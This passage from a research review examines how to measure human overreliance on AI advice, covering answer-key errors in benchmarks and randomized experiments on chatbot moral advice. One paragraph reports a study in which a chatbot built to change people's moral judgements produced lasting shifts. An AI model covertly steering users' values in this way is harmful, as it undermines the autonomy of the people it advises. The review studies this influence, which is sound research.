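One weakness of the audit is that a language model judged the work of other models and no doctor reviewed the disputed keys. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. A language model then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. The key was wrong for 238 and right for 653, so replacing the key with the models' most common answer would have introduced far more errors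 than it removed.

The number of label errors found also depends on who checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. One language model judged 191 labels to be mistaken. When the researchers asked two more models, at least two of the three agreed on 118 mistakes, and all three agreed on 38.

Some answer keys are wrong because the question has no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of 1,047 medical calculation problems, in which automated reviewers flagged 279 keys (26.6%) as likely errors. The causes included misread patient notes and faulty calculations. For some problems, the recommended correction is "not available" rather than a number. Under the old key, a doctor who accepted an AI's correct refusal to calculate would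 have counted as following wrong advice. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven reviews reported at that stage, which is encouraging, but seven reviews are too few to establish how many of the 279 flags were right.

### Is overreliance undefined for open-ended advice?

Correcting a key helps only if there is a correct answer to put in it. Critics of the usual measures can argue that open-ended advice has none:

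1. Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice.
2. Advice can be incorrect only by some standard.
3. Open-ended advice, such as advice about a career or a relationship, has no single standard of correctness.
4. Overreliance on open-ended advice is therefore undefined.

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They argue that the usual measures assume a known right answer, which open-ended tasks rarely have. But they keep the concept of overreliance and change its definition.

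The first premise, that overreliance means following incorrect advice, is narrower than common usage. Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance can also mean handing a task to an AI when it is undesirable to do so. A student who lets a chatbot write her diary may be relying on it too much even if every sentence is excellent. Under this definition, researchers don't have to show that the advice was wrong, but they still have to judge when delegation is undesirable, and the right answer to that may also be uncertain.

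The second premise is hard to deny, and the third is true of much personal advice, but a question with many good answers can still have bad ones. In an example from Wu and colleagues, several antibiotics may be acceptable for a patient with a simple urinary infection, but prescribing opioids for the pain is inappropriate. Their method lets experts mark the acceptable options as alternatives. Career advice can also be uncontroversially bad, such as a recommendation to take a training course that has closed.

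Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a piece of advice is wrong by every standard that applies, accepting it is overreliance. Overreliance is undefined only where reasonable standards conflict. Such conflicts may be common in moral advice and rarer in medical advice, and researchers can measure how often they occur by applying several standards to the same advice.

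### Alternatives to a single label

One option is to grade advice by degree. Wu and colleagues had three doctors rate each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9 by how far its benefits outweighed its harms. A score of 7 or more meant a doctor should recommend the action, 4 to 6 meant the case was uncertain, and 3 or less meant a doctor should not recommend it. Leaving out an action rated 9 counted as a severe error, and leaving out one rated 7 counted as a mild error. Researchers studying reliance could use such a scale to measure how much harm people accept, rather than count the errors they accept.

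The ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. This is good agreement, but the figure leaves out the actions in the uncertain band, where disagreement seems most likely. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 would also count as agreement, even though 4 falls in a different band from 2 and 3. A finer scale makes each borderline decision matter less, but it still needs cut-off points.

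Researchers can also include the experts' disagreement in the results. Suppose experts agree that 20 pieces of an AI's career advice are wrong and disagree about another 20. A person follows 10 of the pieces that everyone calls wrong and 16 of the disputed ones. Counting only the undisputed errors, she follows wrong advice 50% of the time. The rate would be lowest, at 42% (10 ÷ 24), if the only disputed pieces that were wrong were the four she rejected. It would be highest, at 72% (26 ÷ 36), if they were the 16 she followed. Reporting "50%, and between 42% and 72% depending on the disputed cases" is much more informative than reporting a single figure.

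A narrower approach is to count only checkable claims. If a chatbot tells a nurse to retrain as a teacher, researchers can verify the tuition fees and entry requirements it gives. This produces reliable labels, but it may exclude the most important part of the advice, which is the recommendation to retrain. The decision to retrain could be right or wrong whether or not the nurse believes false claims about fees or entry requirements.

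Ibrahim and colleagues prefer to judge reliance by its consequences. They propose that a person relies appropriately if she uses the AI and achieves her goal, and over-relies if she uses it and fails. She under-relies if she fails without the AI when she could have succeeded only by relying on it. Researchers could then use the nurse's answers about her job satisfaction a year later instead of an expert's opinion of the advice.

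To show under-reliance under this definition, researchers must establish that relying on the AI would have changed the outcome, but they don't have to establish the equivalent for overreliance. A nurse who follows excellent advice and loses a teaching post to a stronger candidate therefore counts as having overrelied, even if she would have lost it anyway. The definition would be fairer if overreliance required that she would have done better by relying less. Researchers could then randomly assign people to receive advice or not and compare their outcomes, though this would show an average effect rather than who had overrelied.

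Consequences also take time to appear, and the advice may change what people want. If a chatbot persuades the nurse that a high salary doesn't matter, she may be content with a job she would once have considered a failure. Researchers could ask about her goals beforehand, but people sometimes change their goals for good reasons.

### Randomising opposite advice

Researchers can measure influence without deciding which advice is right. They give some people a recommendation for option A and others a recommendation for option B, at random, and compare their choices:

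influence = share choosing A after advice for A − share choosing A after advice for B

Suppose 70% of people advised to leave a secure job for a start-up choose to leave, compared with 40% of those advised to stay. The advice made a difference of 30 percentage points, which can be measured without deciding whether leaving is wise. If one of the two choices is right, people who received the right advice are also 30 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than people who received the wrong advice, whichever choice is right.

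*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used this design with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one other person. In December 2022, Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether such a sacrifice was right. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

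They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each of them one of these answers. Some participants judged whether to switch the trolley to another track, where it would kill one person, and others whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. A label on the answer either named ChatGPT or described its source as a moral advisor. In both dilemmas, advice in favor of the sacrifice made people more likely to approve of it. In the bridge dilemma, most participants agreed with the advice they saw, whichever side it took. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference.

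Krügel and colleagues also asked participants what they would have decided without the advice, and 80% said they would have made the same judgement. These imagined judgements still depended on which advice people had read. They would have been similar in all groups if people had been able to discount the advice. This comparison is better evidence of unnoticed influence than asking people whether the advice affected them.

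The main weakness is that the analysis covers only the 767 participants (41%) who later correctly identified both the advisor and the advice. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, but it took place after people had read the advice, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. If people who ignored the advice were more likely to forget it, the exclusion would make the effect look larger than it was among everyone who saw the advice.

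The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether one recommendation moved people more than the other. In the start-up example, if 65% of people would leave their jobs without advice, the recommendation to leave raises that share by only five percentage points, while the recommendation to stay lowers it by 25.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a comparison group that received no advice. Of the 111 people in this group, all in Japan, 50.5% approved of switching the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each made one of four decisions after reading advice from ChatGPT, which they were told came from either ChatGPT or an expert. The advice changed judgements about switching the trolley but had no detectable effect on judgements about pushing the stranger, where Krügel and colleagues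 had found that advice reversed the majority view. It also affected which of two surgeons people preferred and, in most conditions, whether they chose ¥90,000 immediately or ¥100,000 a year later.

The group without advice took part in a separate survey about three weeks earlier, so comparisons with it are weaker than those between the randomly assigned groups. Even so, the results suggest that the influence of moral advice varies with the dilemma, and that one experiment's figure shouldn't be generalized to all moral advice.

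### Moral influence that lasts

Later experiments have replaced the short transcript with a conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that favoured following moral rules and another that favoured the best overall consequences. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

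Lyu and colleagues separately estimated each person's inclination toward rules and inclination toward consequences from the pattern of their answers. Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it favoured and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in inclination toward rules and 0.98 in inclination toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

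In a smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people each discussed four situations with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with one that did not. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient, depending on the first chatbot's instructions, and the changes were larger two weeks later. The second chatbot produced no change, so talking about the situations was probably not enough to shift people's views.

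Other researchers give everyone advice that contradicts their first answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgement on the switch dilemma after reading a chatbot's counterargument, and 37% did so on the bridge dilemma. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that people's moral decisions were less stable when advice opposed their first choice, and that AI and human advice had similar effects. These figures need no reference answer either, but they include people who would have changed their minds on a second look even without the advice.

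Contradicting everyone causes another problem when a question has a right answer. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* used this method for its questions about population, so the AI's advice was wrong exactly when the participant's first answer was right. Somebody who knew 80% of the answers got wrong advice 80% of the time, while somebody who knew 20% got it only 20% of the time. Comparing how people responded to right and wrong advice would therefore partly mean comparing people who knew the answers with people who didn't.

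### Influence without a verdict

Randomly assigning people opposing advice shows how far the advice moves them, but not whether they should have moved. Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT threatens to corrupt its users' moral judgement, because its advice is inconsistent and people follow it anyway. The inconsistency does show that some users will be given the opposite advice to others. But each participant saw only one answer and could not know that ChatGPT also argued the opposite, so a consistent chatbot could have influenced them just as much. An undecided participant who read a reasonable argument may have been right to give it some weight.

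People who follow advice may be persuaded by the reasons given or may simply defer to the recommendation. *Justification optional* compared moral advice with and without an argument in an experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted both about equally readily, whether the advice appeared to come from a chatbot or a human advisor. Persuasion by argument is therefore a less likely explanation, at least for short written advice. The researchers suggest that advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

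As in the index-fund experiment, the measured influence is a net figure, so people who do the opposite of what the chatbot advises cancel out some of those who follow it. Because researchers usually give equal numbers of people each recommendation, the experiments don't show which way a real chatbot would move the public. That depends on how often it gives each answer, which can change when developers update it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If people follow both kinds of advice equally readily, such a change could shift many users' judgements in the same direction even if they rely on the chatbot as much as before.
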